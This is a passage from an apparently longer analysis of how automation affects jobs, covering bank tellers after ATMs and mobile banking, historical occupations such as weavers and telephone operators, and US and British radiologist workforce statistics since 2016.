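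Pay is another reason to doubt that selling turned tellers into scarce specialists, who should have earned more. The median teller earned $24,100 in 2010, 71% of the median for all American workers, and new tellers learned the job in about a month. Autor's general explanation for such cases is that newcomers hold down pay when plenty of people can do the remaining tasks. Tellers' pay has since improved relative to the overall median, reaching 84% in 2025, while the number of teller jobs has fallen sharply. Bookkeeping clerks' jobs also became fewer and better paid.

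### How much was deregulation?

Banks also opened branches because many states relaxed their limits on branching, both within the state and across its borders, during the 1980s and 1990s. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out this change in a comment on Bessen's article, and Autor mentions it in a parenthesis. Congress had meanwhile begun to phase out the ceiling on the interest banks could pay depositors. *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi, 1996) describes the fierce competition for deposits that followed and names cash machines as one way banks competed.

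Deregulation is a serious alternative to the cash machine as an explanation for the new branches. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025), a study of branch openings and closures, identifies deregulation as the main driver of the industry's restructuring in the earlier period. The lesson depends heavily on how much of the expansion the machines caused. If banks would have opened all the new urban branches anyway, the machines reduced the number of urban tellers by 35%, and deregulation offset most of the loss. If banks expanded only because the machines made branches cheaper, the machines' net effect was a loss of only 7%.

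If new branches were smaller than old ones, they may also have lowered the average number of tellers per branch, regardless of cash machines. Suppose a region had 100 branches with 20 tellers each and banks added 43 branches with eight tellers each. For the average to fall by about a third, to 13, the old branches must have gone down to about 15 tellers each, a cut of about a quarter. Small new branches could therefore account for part of the fall in Bessen's average, but not all of it, because the old branches would have had to lose some tellers even if the new ones had employed nobody.

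The two causes probably worked together, since a bank that is allowed to open branches has more reason to do so when each one is cheaper to run. Bessen's figures do not separate their effects.

### The decline, and two ways of counting it

In 1997 Craig reported that some analysts expected banks to cut as many as 400,000 jobs over the next decade. Total bank employment had already fallen by more than 6% from its 1989 peak, which Craig attributed to technology. *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), a longer study by Craig, found that technology explained the fall only at large banks. But the analysts' forecast looked wrong after the number of full-time tellers rose by a quarter between 2000 and 2007.

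In June 2011, President Obama cited the cash machine as technology that lets businesses manage with far fewer workers. In 2015, Conversable Economist compared this remark with Bessen's data, which then ended in 2010. By 2015 there were 20% fewer full-time tellers than in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also failed to foresee the decline, projecting in 2012 that teller employment would grow by 1% by 2020.

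The size of the decline depends on the data series. The full-time figures come from a household survey. The larger figures count teller jobs, including part-time ones, and the 2023 figure in the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers.

| Year | Full-time tellers | All teller jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 274,000 | |
| 2007 | 342,000 | |
| 2010 | 332,000 | 560,000 |
| 2016 | 235,000 | |
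| 2019 | 241,000 | |
| 2022 | 164,000 | |
| 2023 | 163,000 | 341,000 |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,000 |

Part-time work explains most of the difference between the columns. Excluding the 27% who worked part time in 2010 leaves about 409,000 of the 560,000 jobs. The remaining difference of about 77,000 probably reflects differences in method. A household survey depends on how people describe their own jobs, and a teller whose job title is "customer service representative" may well give that as an occupation. Totals for 2010 also vary, from Autor's 550,000 to about 600,000 in a case study by the University of Michigan's Ford School.

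The full-time series fell by half between 2010 and 2022, and two single-year drops, of 49,000 in 2011 and 52,000 in 2021, make up 60% of the loss. The 2011 drop may partly reflect a change in classification. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics series for "financial clerks, all other" begins that year with 64,000 people, some of whom may have been counted as tellers in 2010. Measured from 2011, the fall to 2022 is 42%.

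New job titles make the loss of teller jobs harder to measure. An American Bankers Association official quoted by Bankrate says tellers are becoming "universal bankers", who work both at the counter and at the desks where customers have longer conversations. A teller who becomes one still works at the bank but may no longer be counted as a teller.

Relabelling can hardly explain the whole decline, because the total number of teller jobs fell by 39% between 2010 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current handbook page, *Tellers*, projects a further fall of 13%, to 294,500 jobs in 2035. It attributes this to customers visiting branches less because they bank online, and to better machines that let each branch operate with fewer tellers. For example, a video kiosk lets one teller serve customers at several branches. Banks will still need to fill about 26,800 teller openings a year, all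 to replace people who leave.

### Oks's argument about the phone

Bank tellers' jobs survived the cash machine, but many later disappeared. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the later losses to mobile banking, which removed the need for branches, whereas cash machines had only replaced tasks inside them. Banks with cash machines still operated through branches, and every new branch needed a few tellers. Customers who could bank on their phones had little use for branches or the relationship bankers in them. Oks argues that replacing workers takes more than automating their tasks one at a time, and that the larger losses come when a new technology lets a business organise itself differently.

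The Check 21 Act of 2003 made it legally possible for people to deposit cheques from their phones, as Brookings explains. The number of full-time tellers peaked in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. The number of bank branches peaked in 2010, according to Narayanan and colleagues, and began to fall faster around 2015.

Bessen's own theory of saturated demand offers a rival explanation. American banks may have run out of places where a new branch was worth opening. The 2012 handbook suggested this when it mentioned areas with an abundance of banks. But saturation alone should make the number of branches level off, with fewer tellers in each, and gives banks no reason to close existing branches. Since many branches closed, something must also have reduced demand for them, as Oks argues.

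The pandemic is another possible cause, but it came too late to explain the whole decline. The number of full-time tellers fell by 91,000 between 2010 and 2019, more than half of the total loss to 2022. The pandemic did speed up branch closures, and Narayanan and colleagues call it a "teachable moment" in which many people learned they could manage without a nearby branch. If it had only kept customers away for a while, teller numbers should have recovered afterwards, but by 2025 just 20,000 of the 78,000 full-time jobs lost after 2019 had returned.

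Mergers do not explain the timing of the decline well. Before 2010, large banks rapidly bought up small ones, and the number of banks fell sharply while the number of branches grew. Craig estimated that, other things equal, an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2%. Since 2010, the numbers of banks and branches have both fallen. Banks may now close overlapping branches when they merge, but the earlier wave of mergers shows that they do so only when they see little value in keeping them.

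The most direct evidence on closures comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who used American data from 2001 to 2023 to compare the branches each bank closed with those it kept. Banks were more likely to close branches in areas where people had more education and were more likely to own shares. Mobile phone location data showed that people there visited branches less often. Changes in local lending explained very little. Because the comparison is within each bank, a bank's general policy or financial trouble cannot account for the result.

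These findings support Oks's argument but suggest a somewhat different mechanism. In Narayanan and colleagues' account, a branch is valuable largely because its customers leave their money there at low interest. Customers who bank by phone can more easily move their savings to accounts that pay more, so the bank makes less from them even if some still visit the branch. The researchers infer this from local demographics rather than from data on individual customers' phone use, and they do not count tellers.

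Narayanan and colleagues cite two studies that suggest other causes. In one, low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis reduced the profit on deposits. In the other, non-bank lenders took loan business from banks, which contributed to branch closures between 2011 and 2017. Narayanan and colleagues also note that branches per head have fallen twice as fast in the European Union as in the United States, and that phone payments spread faster in many other countries. In the Netherlands, an extreme case, 85% of branches have closed. The international pattern fits Oks's argument, although European banks differ from American ones in many other ways.

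The contrast between cash machines and phones is also less sharp than Oks's title suggests. By the late 1990s Bank One averaged five off-site machines per branch, according to the Boston Fed, so its customers could already get cash without visiting a branch. Banks also offered home banking by computer, at about 5 cents a transaction. Internet-only banks still had trouble with cash and deposits, for which customers needed a machine. Phones later solved much of the deposit problem, and card and electronic payments reduced the need for cash. Shops that take in less cash have less reason to want a bank nearby. Part of the teller's core task therefore disappeared because customers stopped needing it, rather than because a machine took it over.

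Branch closures alone would explain the 39% fall in teller jobs only if banks had closed 39% of their branches. If they closed fewer, the remaining branches must have fewer tellers on average than before. Mobile banking could have caused that too, since a quieter branch needs fewer tellers, but better cash machines have the same effect.

### What one national series can establish

Machines took over much of the handling of cash, and for decades teller employment did not collapse, so automating a core task does not always quickly eliminate a job. The teller figures also show that a job can still be at risk after surviving its first wave of automation. Autor, whose article did much to spread the example, warned that it "should not be taken as paradigmatic".

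The employment figures don't show how many tellers there would have been without cash machines. If teller employment would otherwise have grown by a third between 1980 and 2010, as the population and its banking needs grew, there would have been about 667,000 tellers in 2010. In that case, the machines eliminated more than 100,000 jobs even though the total rose. If employment would otherwise have stayed flat, the machines created 50,000 jobs. The figures don't favour either assumption, and the same problem arises in estimating how mobile banking affected the decline after 2010.

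Bessen's article and Autor's rely on national totals and averages, which combine the effects of cash machines, looser branching laws and the country's growth. Comparisons between banks or places could separate these effects better. In the late 1970s Citibank installed cash machines in all of its New York branches within about a year, and other banks followed at different speeds, so a researcher with staffing records could compare teller numbers at early and late adopters. States also relaxed their branching laws at different times, which would help to separate the effect of the laws from that of the machines.

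## Historical record: occupations that grew, shrank or vanished

People often cite bank tellers as an example of a job that survived automation, but they choose it largely because the job survived. Jobs that machines eliminated are easier to forget. Comparing tellers with weavers, steelworkers, telephone operators and lift operators helps correct for this bias. Some of these occupations grew for a century after machines took over the main task, and one disappeared.

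### Weavers and steelworkers

During the 19th century, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew, according to *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016). Each weaver could make 50 times as much cloth per hour, so total weaving hours could grow only if output rose more than fiftyfold. It probably did, since Bessen reports elsewhere that consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the century. If American mills supplied a constant share of that cloth, weaving hours roughly doubled, and the cotton textile industry's total labour more than tripled because its overall productivity rose less, by nearly thirtyfold.

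Some of this growth came from work moving out of the home. Bessen notes in the VoxEU column that in the early 19th century, families on farms spent a great deal of time making much of their own cloth. Those hours did not count as jobs. As families stopped weaving and bought cloth from mills instead, the mills needed more workers, so paid jobs grew faster than the total amount of weaving work.

Cloth consumption grew rapidly after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, and steel consumption grew after American producers adopted the Bessemer process, a much faster way of making steel, in 1856. Jobs in both industries grew alongside automation for a century or more, then fell sharply. In 1958 the broadwoven fabric industry employed over 300,000 production workers and the primary steel industry over 500,000. By 2011 the figures were 16,000 and 100,000, falls of about 95% and 80%. Foreign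 competition explains some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of it came before extensive globalisation, according to Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*.

A slowdown in productivity growth does not explain the reversal in cotton and steel well, because productivity in both industries grew at similar rates while jobs were increasing and while they were disappearing. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011. If nearly thirtyfold of that came in the 19th century, roughly another 27-fold rise followed. By the time jobs were disappearing, people had most of the cloth they wanted, as Bessen's model of demand predicts. Some other technologies do bring only small gains. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers without raising productivity enough to create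 jobs elsewhere, and Quartz (2026) gives the example of self-checkout kiosks in grocery shops.

### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Telephone operators' core task was connecting calls by plugging wires into a board. They kept their jobs for decades after Almon Strowger invented a switch in 1889 that could connect calls automatically. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

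*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) points out that the delay is surprising because AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. AT&T also had a strong reason to automate, since operators made up over half of its workforce. Its status as a regulated monopoly is probably not the main explanation, because the state-run telephone systems in Britain and Australia also automated slowly. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912 and closed their last manual ones in 1976 and 1991, respectively.

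AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the equipment could match operators on speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers recommended it for large cities, where they expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

By then AT&T had built most of its business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. Telephones had no dials, because callers told the operator whom they wanted. In cities with several exchanges, a telephone number was the exchange's name followed by four digits, and callers could not enter the name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T eventually put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name.

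It also had to distribute new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or move them to new buildings, and teach the public to dial. Each exchange needed temporary operators in the months before the change, to fill jobs that were about to disappear. Automation replaced wages with the fixed cost of equipment, so prices had to change, and regulators had to approve the new ones. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, although the final switch took only minutes.

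In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a company saves money when connected tasks use the same technology. Suppose a unit of telephone service costs 85 cents when people do everything, and using different methods for switching and the work around it adds 15 cents. Automating only the switchboard saves 10 cents but adds those 15, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating the surrounding work too saves another 10 cents and removes the mismatch, so the cost falls to 65 cents. Automating both requires the company to pay for much more machinery, so it may keep everything manual for years and then automate it all at once.

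The operators' other tasks seem to have done little to protect their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross considered whether switching was hard to automate because operators also monitored calls and wrote bills, but AT&T gave those tasks to other workers when it installed the machines. The difficulty of redesigning the company protected operators more, but only temporarily, because AT&T could reuse each solution, such as the lettered dial, at every later exchange.

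The remaining delay came mostly from small towns. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion. Manual switching became very difficult in big cities but stayed manageable in small places, where a machine saved much less. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of cities outside the largest 500.

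Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, a history published by the Richmond Fed, puts more emphasis on wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs, which presumably made operators harder to hire, were no more likely to automate early. A national rise in wages might still explain why AT&T started in 1919, even if local labour markets had no effect on which cities it converted first.

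### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators kept growing for about 30 years after AT&T began to automate, apart from a temporary dip. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) gives census figures of 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Price reports about 342,000 operators in the middle of the century, and ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts the peak in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000 at AT&T alone. These sources count operators differently (Price's figure for 1920 is 178,000), but they agree that the number was much higher by about 1950.

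By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system had automatic service. But operators kept their jobs, partly because demand for telephone service was growing and they still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. A copper shortage caused by the Second World War also helped them for a while by stopping the installation of new automatic exchanges.

The national total does not show the heavy local losses. Feigenbaum and Gross studied about 2,850 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 got automatic service by 1940, typically all at once. The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50–80% immediately after the change. The total number of operators, including older women, fell by nearly half. Cities that had not yet automated serve as a comparison group, which the national figures for bank tellers lack.

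Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women from one census to the next to find out what happened to those who lost their jobs. Many had changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that users of the genealogy site FamilySearch had linked to census records. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Former operators who had jobs were more often in lower-paying occupations.

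The employment rate of later groups of young women did not fall after automation, because other employers hired more typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Automation mainly hurt women who were already operators, particularly the older ones for whom the job was a career.

Young workers became a minority of the remaining operators. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of telephone industry operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 69% to 28%. The calls that operators still handled were more complicated and required more experience. As in Gans's model of task bundling, automation removed much of the junior work but left senior jobs in place.

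The senior jobs did not last either. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because she could not foresee a machine that would handle the variety of calls operators still took, such as credit card and conference calls. AT&T's system installed its first permanent electronic exchange the following year. By 1984 there were 40,000 operators, nearly 90% fewer than at mid-century, and in 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460.

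### Lift operators and the 1950 census

By Bessen's count, lift operator is the only occupation in the 1950 census that automation had largely eliminated by 2010. Statisticians merge occupations that become very small into broader categories, so he checked each occupation they had merged or renamed. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 others disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

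The finding is accurate as Bessen words it, but it is weak evidence that automation leaves jobs intact. An occupation can lose nearly all of its workers and still count as a survivor, as telephone operators did. The finding also leaves out any occupation that machines eliminated before 1950.

The count also depends on what qualifies as automation. Bessen attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence, and he excludes self-service technology, such as airline ticket kiosks, because it moves work to customers. But passengers in an automatic lift press the buttons themselves, and telephone users dial for themselves. On a strict reading of Bessen's rule, automation might not have eliminated even lift operators. A looser rule that included obsolete technology would raise the count to six.

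Lift operators kept their jobs long after the automatic lift appeared in 1900, as Americans took about five decades to become comfortable with it, according to Fox News. Once they did, operators had few other tasks left to do. This is one of the rare jobs where automating the core task came close to meeting the whole-role definition.

Given such delays, a forecast's failure to come true within a few years is also weak evidence that a job is safe. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning specialists, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants and bank loan officers. Bessen pointed out in 2016 that none had been completely automated. He may have been right to doubt the forecast, but three years is much shorter than the time it took to replace lift and telephone operators.

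### When machines make most of the decisions

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, are a more recent case. Software makes about 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, but the number of moderators grew for at least part of the time the software was spreading. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in May 2017 that the company had 4,500 reviewers and would add 3,000 more. By 2020 the company reported about 15,000, many of them employed by contractors.

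Those headcounts are too old to show how recent AI systems have affected the job. They also reflect public pressure on Facebook to remove harmful posts, so the growth is not evidence that cheaper moderation increased demand for it. It is also hard to infer the number of jobs from the percentages. If the machines' share of decisions rises from 94% to 98%, the human share falls by two-thirds, from 6% to 2%. But moderators would have as much work as before if the number of decisions tripled or each remaining case took three times as long.

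### What separates the outcomes

Typesetters lost work to designers. Designers used to draw a page, send it to a typesetter, mark corrections on the proof and send it back. Desktop publishing software, which spread in the 1980s, let designers make the changes themselves, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters.

The table gives the number of years from the technology's introduction to peak employment. The figure for lift operators is a guess based on when passengers accepted automatic lifts.

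| Occupation | Core task automated | Years from automation to peak employment | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | Weaving cloth | 100 or more, from 1814 | Grew; textile production jobs later fell about 95% (1958–2011) | People bought far more cloth until they had enough |
| Steelworkers | Making steel from iron | About 100 or more, from 1856 | Grew, then fell about 80% (1958–2011) | Demand grew quickly, then slowed |
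| Telephone operators | Connecting calls | About 30 from AT&T's first dial telephones, 60 from the invention | Grew, then almost vanished | AT&T automated slowly while calls increased; later machines took the remaining work |
| Lift operators | Running the lift | Perhaps 50, from 1900 | Vanished | Passengers were wary at first; few other tasks remained |
| Typesetters | Composing pages | None; jobs fell as the software spread | Shrank | Designers could do the work themselves |
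| Bank tellers | Handling cash | About 40, from 1969 | Held up, then fell 39% (2010–2025) | Banks opened branches, then customers stopped needing them |
| Content moderators | Judging posts | Too early to say | Grew until at least 2020 | Platforms came under pressure to moderate more |

Demand best explains the longest periods of job growth, which were in cloth and steel. Removing the operator from a lift gives people little reason to ride it more, so demand did not grow in a comparable way to offset the lost operator jobs.

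An occupation's survival also depends on who uses the machine. Weavers ran the power looms, so they shared in the industry's growth. Desktop publishing made typesetting cheaper, but the work went to designers. Telephone callers and lift passengers took over part of the operators' work without pay. A growing market therefore protects an occupation only if people in that occupation still do some of the work.

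The difficulty of adopting a machine affects when jobs disappear more than whether they do. Telephone and lift operators kept their jobs longer because AT&T had to redesign its business and building owners had to wait for passengers to trust automatic lifts. Typesetters lost their jobs sooner, perhaps because a designer could start using typesetting software without much change elsewhere.

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule from these explanations. The cases are included because they are well known or well documented, and there are almost as many explanations as outcomes, so some combination would fit nearly any result. The dates are also open to interpretation. Telephone operators' jobs grew for either 30 or 60 years, depending on when automation is said to begin. Even so, weavers, steelworkers and telephone operators all followed the same pattern as tellers, whose jobs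 survived for decades and then declined.

Estimating how often each outcome occurs requires data on occupations that were not chosen for their stories. Bessen's 2016 paper attempts this for American occupations from 1980 to 2013, measuring automation by the share of workers who used computers. At the average level of computer use, employment in an occupation grew about 1.7% a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, which reduced the net gain to about 0.45% a year. Bessen explains in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* that low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs and high-wage ones tended to gain them.

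The computers may not have caused the growth, because employers may have bought more of them for occupations that were expanding anyway. Computer use is also an imperfect measure of automation. It has a correlation of only 0.45 with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation was. If a machine replaces everyone in a job, nobody is left to report using a computer, so the measure misses occupations that automation eliminated.

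Bessen concluded in 2016 that the cash machine might be "more a representative example than an exception". By then, teller numbers had been falling for several years.

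## Workforce statistics: radiologists since 2016

By most counts the United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016, when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number in practice has grown by about 10% in ten years. The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

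Much of this growth only kept up with the population. *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a Yale study in which the number of practising radiologists rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, but the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals grapple with radiologist shortage* cites figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges in which the number of active radiologists fell by 1% between 2007 and 2021.

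The official count of radiologist jobs is lower than any of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 in 2025. It also lists 367,400 jobs under "Physicians, all other", which may include radiologists whose employers did not report a specialty. The Bureau projects 29,600 radiologist jobs in 2035, a rise of 3%, compared with 3.5% for total American employment, according to its *Employment Projections* (2026). A CNN article reposted as GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) gives 5% growth for "employment in radiology" from 2024 to 2034. That figure may describe the technologists who take the scans, because Wagedex's *Career Outlook* gives the Bureau's projection for radiologists as 2.7% over the same years.

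Training places have grown faster than the workforce. Works in Progress counts a record 1,208 residency positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Yale study gives 1,449, up a third from 1,090 in 2010, perhaps because it includes programmes in interventional radiology, where doctors use live images to guide procedures. New residents need five or six years to qualify, so much of the increase has yet to reach hospitals. The share of radiologists who quit practice each year has also risen, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology, and most of that rise came before the pandemic. In a workforce of 38,000, that means about 530 extra departures a year, which offsets more than a third of each year's intake.

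### Vacancies and pay

Employers are clearly looking for radiologists, but how long they take to find them is less clear. The recruiting site RadBoard counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs in May 2026, roughly one for every five practising radiologists, though some jobs may appear in several adverts. A fifth of the adverts had been up for more than 60 days. According to a summary by the Brazilian company RT Medical, RadBoard found that about a quarter of openings fill within a week, while others stay open for months. In Nebraska, 68% of open adverts were more than two months old, compared with 14% in New York.

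*Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, published by the staffing firm Medicus, cites a much longer industry benchmark, a median of 188 days to fill a post. The two figures may measure different things, since an employer can take down an advert long before a doctor signs a contract. In a survey described in AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, 67% of radiologists said their practices were short of staff.

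Radiologists' average pay in 2025 is given as either $520,000 or $571,000. These are probably results from consecutive years of the same kind of survey. The higher figure, from the medical news service Medscape, is 9% above the previous year's, which must have been about $524,000, and an article written in 2025 would have used the survey covering 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower figure, a median of $420,860 for May 2025, probably because a median is less affected by a few very high earners and a survey of employers is likely to miss the profits of doctors who own a share of their practice. *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, by Carey, reports that standard daytime posts are advertised at around $500,000, which is between the Bureau's median and the two averages.

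Radiologists' average pay of $520,000 was 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real increase was closer to 12%. That is a healthy rise, but smaller than readers would expect from headlines about the severe shortage of radiologists.

### The British figures

Britain has unusually complete data, because every radiology department in the country answers the Royal College of Radiologists' annual census. The *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* shows that the consultant workforce grew by 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year. The College puts the shortfall at 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32% of the number it thinks the country needs, and expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030.

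The College campaigns for more training places and calculates the shortfall itself, so the 32% is best read as an estimate of need rather than a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice as many as the year before. One newly qualified radiologist told the College they had waited until December for a job because hospitals kept cancelling posts for lack of money. Hospitals spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants. A country can therefore fail to hire the radiologists it needs for reasons unrelated to AI.

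### Why doctors order more scans

American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites from the Journal of the American College of Radiology. An ageing population explains some of this rise, since older people need more scans.

Doctors also order more scans for each patient they see. In England, the number of CT scans requested by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the wider growth in imaging partly to clinical guidelines that add scans without anyone checking who will read them, and partly to doctors' growing reluctance to take risks. It suspects that some emergency scans replace a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion.

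Waiting time also affects how many scans doctors order. Insured patients pay little of a scan's price themselves, so the main deterrent to ordering one is often the wait for the result. A doctor who would treat a patient without a scan if the report took three days may order one if it arrives within the hour. Works in Progress gives the example of whole-body CT, which hospitals once kept for exceptional trauma cases and now use routinely because it has become much faster.

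Patients have recently waited longer for their scans to be read. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* describes a study of 2.6 million scans of Medicare patients. The average time to a report rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, and for CT it more than quadrupled. Longer waits should have discouraged doctors from ordering scans, yet they ordered more, so ageing, guidelines and habit must have outweighed the delay. This makes it doubtful that AI caused much of the growth by making imaging cheaper, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests. AI may have sped up the taking of scans, but until at least 2023 it had not shortened the wait for a report.

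### From film to digital

Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a better example of what happens when reading gets faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. The median time to report X-rays of emergency patients who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. According to Works in Progress, which collects these figures, no radiologists lost their jobs.

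Whether such gains threaten jobs depends on how much the workload grows. If a radiologist had spent half the day on X-rays and half on CT, the same workload would take about 65% of the old hours after the switch, and volume would have to grow by 55% to fill the day again. If CT had taken three-quarters of the day, volume would have to grow by 74%. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and the number of patients also grew. Demand therefore seems to have grown just enough to meet the condition in the economic models, although this comparison combines figures from one Canadian hospital with American insurance records.

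Cheaper reading probably did not cause the whole 60%. A radiologist who commented on the Works in Progress article objected that the growth in imaging, particularly CT and MRI, was well under way before hospitals gave up film. The average American radiologist's workload did indeed rise by 25% between 1991–92 and 2002–03, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase*.

Each scan also came to contain more images, which a count of scans doesn't measure. *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging* tracked CT and MRI at one institution, where the number of studies rose by about 75% between 1999 and 2010. The number of images each radiologist had to read per minute rose much more, from 2.9 to 16.1. Better scanners produced more and thinner slices, and radiologists used part of the time they had saved to read the extra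 images.

Digital systems made radiologists faster but left the reading to them, much as power looms left weavers at work in the mills, so more scans meant more work for radiologists. This precedent only partly answers the question about AI. If software did the reading, more scans would create work for radiologists only through the other parts of their job.

### How much of the job is reading

The share of radiologists' work that isn't reading images is in dispute. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) estimates that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, based on a trained observer following 14 hospital radiologists in late 2012. By Amdahl's law, if reading took no time and everything else took as long as before, a radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many patients, and hospitals could do the old volume of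 work with 64% of the staff.

Another reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now read scans from home with almost no contact with patients or other doctors. The study's summary does describe its subject as the "on-site hospital radiologist", and remote work has spread since. The American College of Radiology's *Maximum Capacity* reports that about 52% of radiologists said they worked remotely in 2023, up from 47% a year earlier, though some of them presumably also spend days in a hospital. In Britain, about 10% of consultant radiologists now do most of their work for companies that read scans remotely, more than double the number five years ago.

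For some of these doctors reading is nearly the whole job. Jeff Chang, who co-founded an AI company after a decade as an emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez of reading 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Over ten hours, that is one every three or four minutes. The ceiling rises steeply as the share of reading grows:

| Radiologist | Time spent reading | Ceiling on output if reading took no time |
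|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff in 2012 (Dhanoa and colleagues) | 36% | 1.56 times |
| British consultants in 2025 (Royal College of Radiologists) | 48% | 1.92 times |
| A remote reader (assumed share) | 90% | 10 times |

The British figure is the most useful of the three because it is recent and covers a whole country, although it relies on department heads' estimates and includes reading done while teaching residents. It can also be roughly compared with demand. Output per consultant would have to rise by 47% to make up the College's 32% shortfall. A rise to 1.92 times the current level would cover that, and growth in complex scans at the recent pace would use up the spare capacity in less than five years. On these numbers, software that did all of the reading would still not put British consultants out of work for some time.

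That estimate is fragile because it assumes that the rest of the job grows in step with the number of scans, which is roughly true of calls from other doctors but not of teaching or professional training. If the extra patients needed little of a consultant's time, one consultant could serve many more than the ceiling allows. The estimate also treats the remaining tasks as fixed, but they have been changing. British consultants spend about 6.4 hours a week in meetings where specialists discuss patients, up from four in 2015. The College thinks better administrative support, possibly from AI, could cut that time.

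The averages also combine radiologists who spend different shares of their time reading scans. If reading were automated, a hospital consultant who runs those meetings and performs biopsies would still have plenty to do, but a remote reader would have very little. Employers might then need fewer remote readers while still struggling to hire hospital staff.

### What growth before automation can show

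The statistics are good evidence against the advice Hinton gave in 2016. American programmes have about 1,200 places a year, and training takes five years. If they had followed his advice and admitted no one after 2016, roughly 6,000 radiologists who qualified between 2022 and 2026 would be missing, about 16% of the profession, and patients would be waiting even longer for results.

These statistics are much weaker evidence about automation, because radiologists still read the scans. AI is common in hospitals but usually assists with a few kinds of finding, and its measured effect on workloads has been small. If software had taken over the reading, reports should have come back faster and each radiologist should have handled far more patients, but the Medicare figures show reports getting slower. The growth in headcount since 2016 therefore came before the core task was automated, and it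 could have happened without AI. Tellers and telephone operators are more relevant cases, because they kept their jobs for decades after machines began doing the main part of the work.

### Did the forecast worsen the shortage?

A forecast that a job will vanish can create a shortage by deterring people from training for it. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI may discourage medical students and make the shortage worse. Some people did choose other careers for this reason, but their choices would shrink the workforce only if training places went unfilled.

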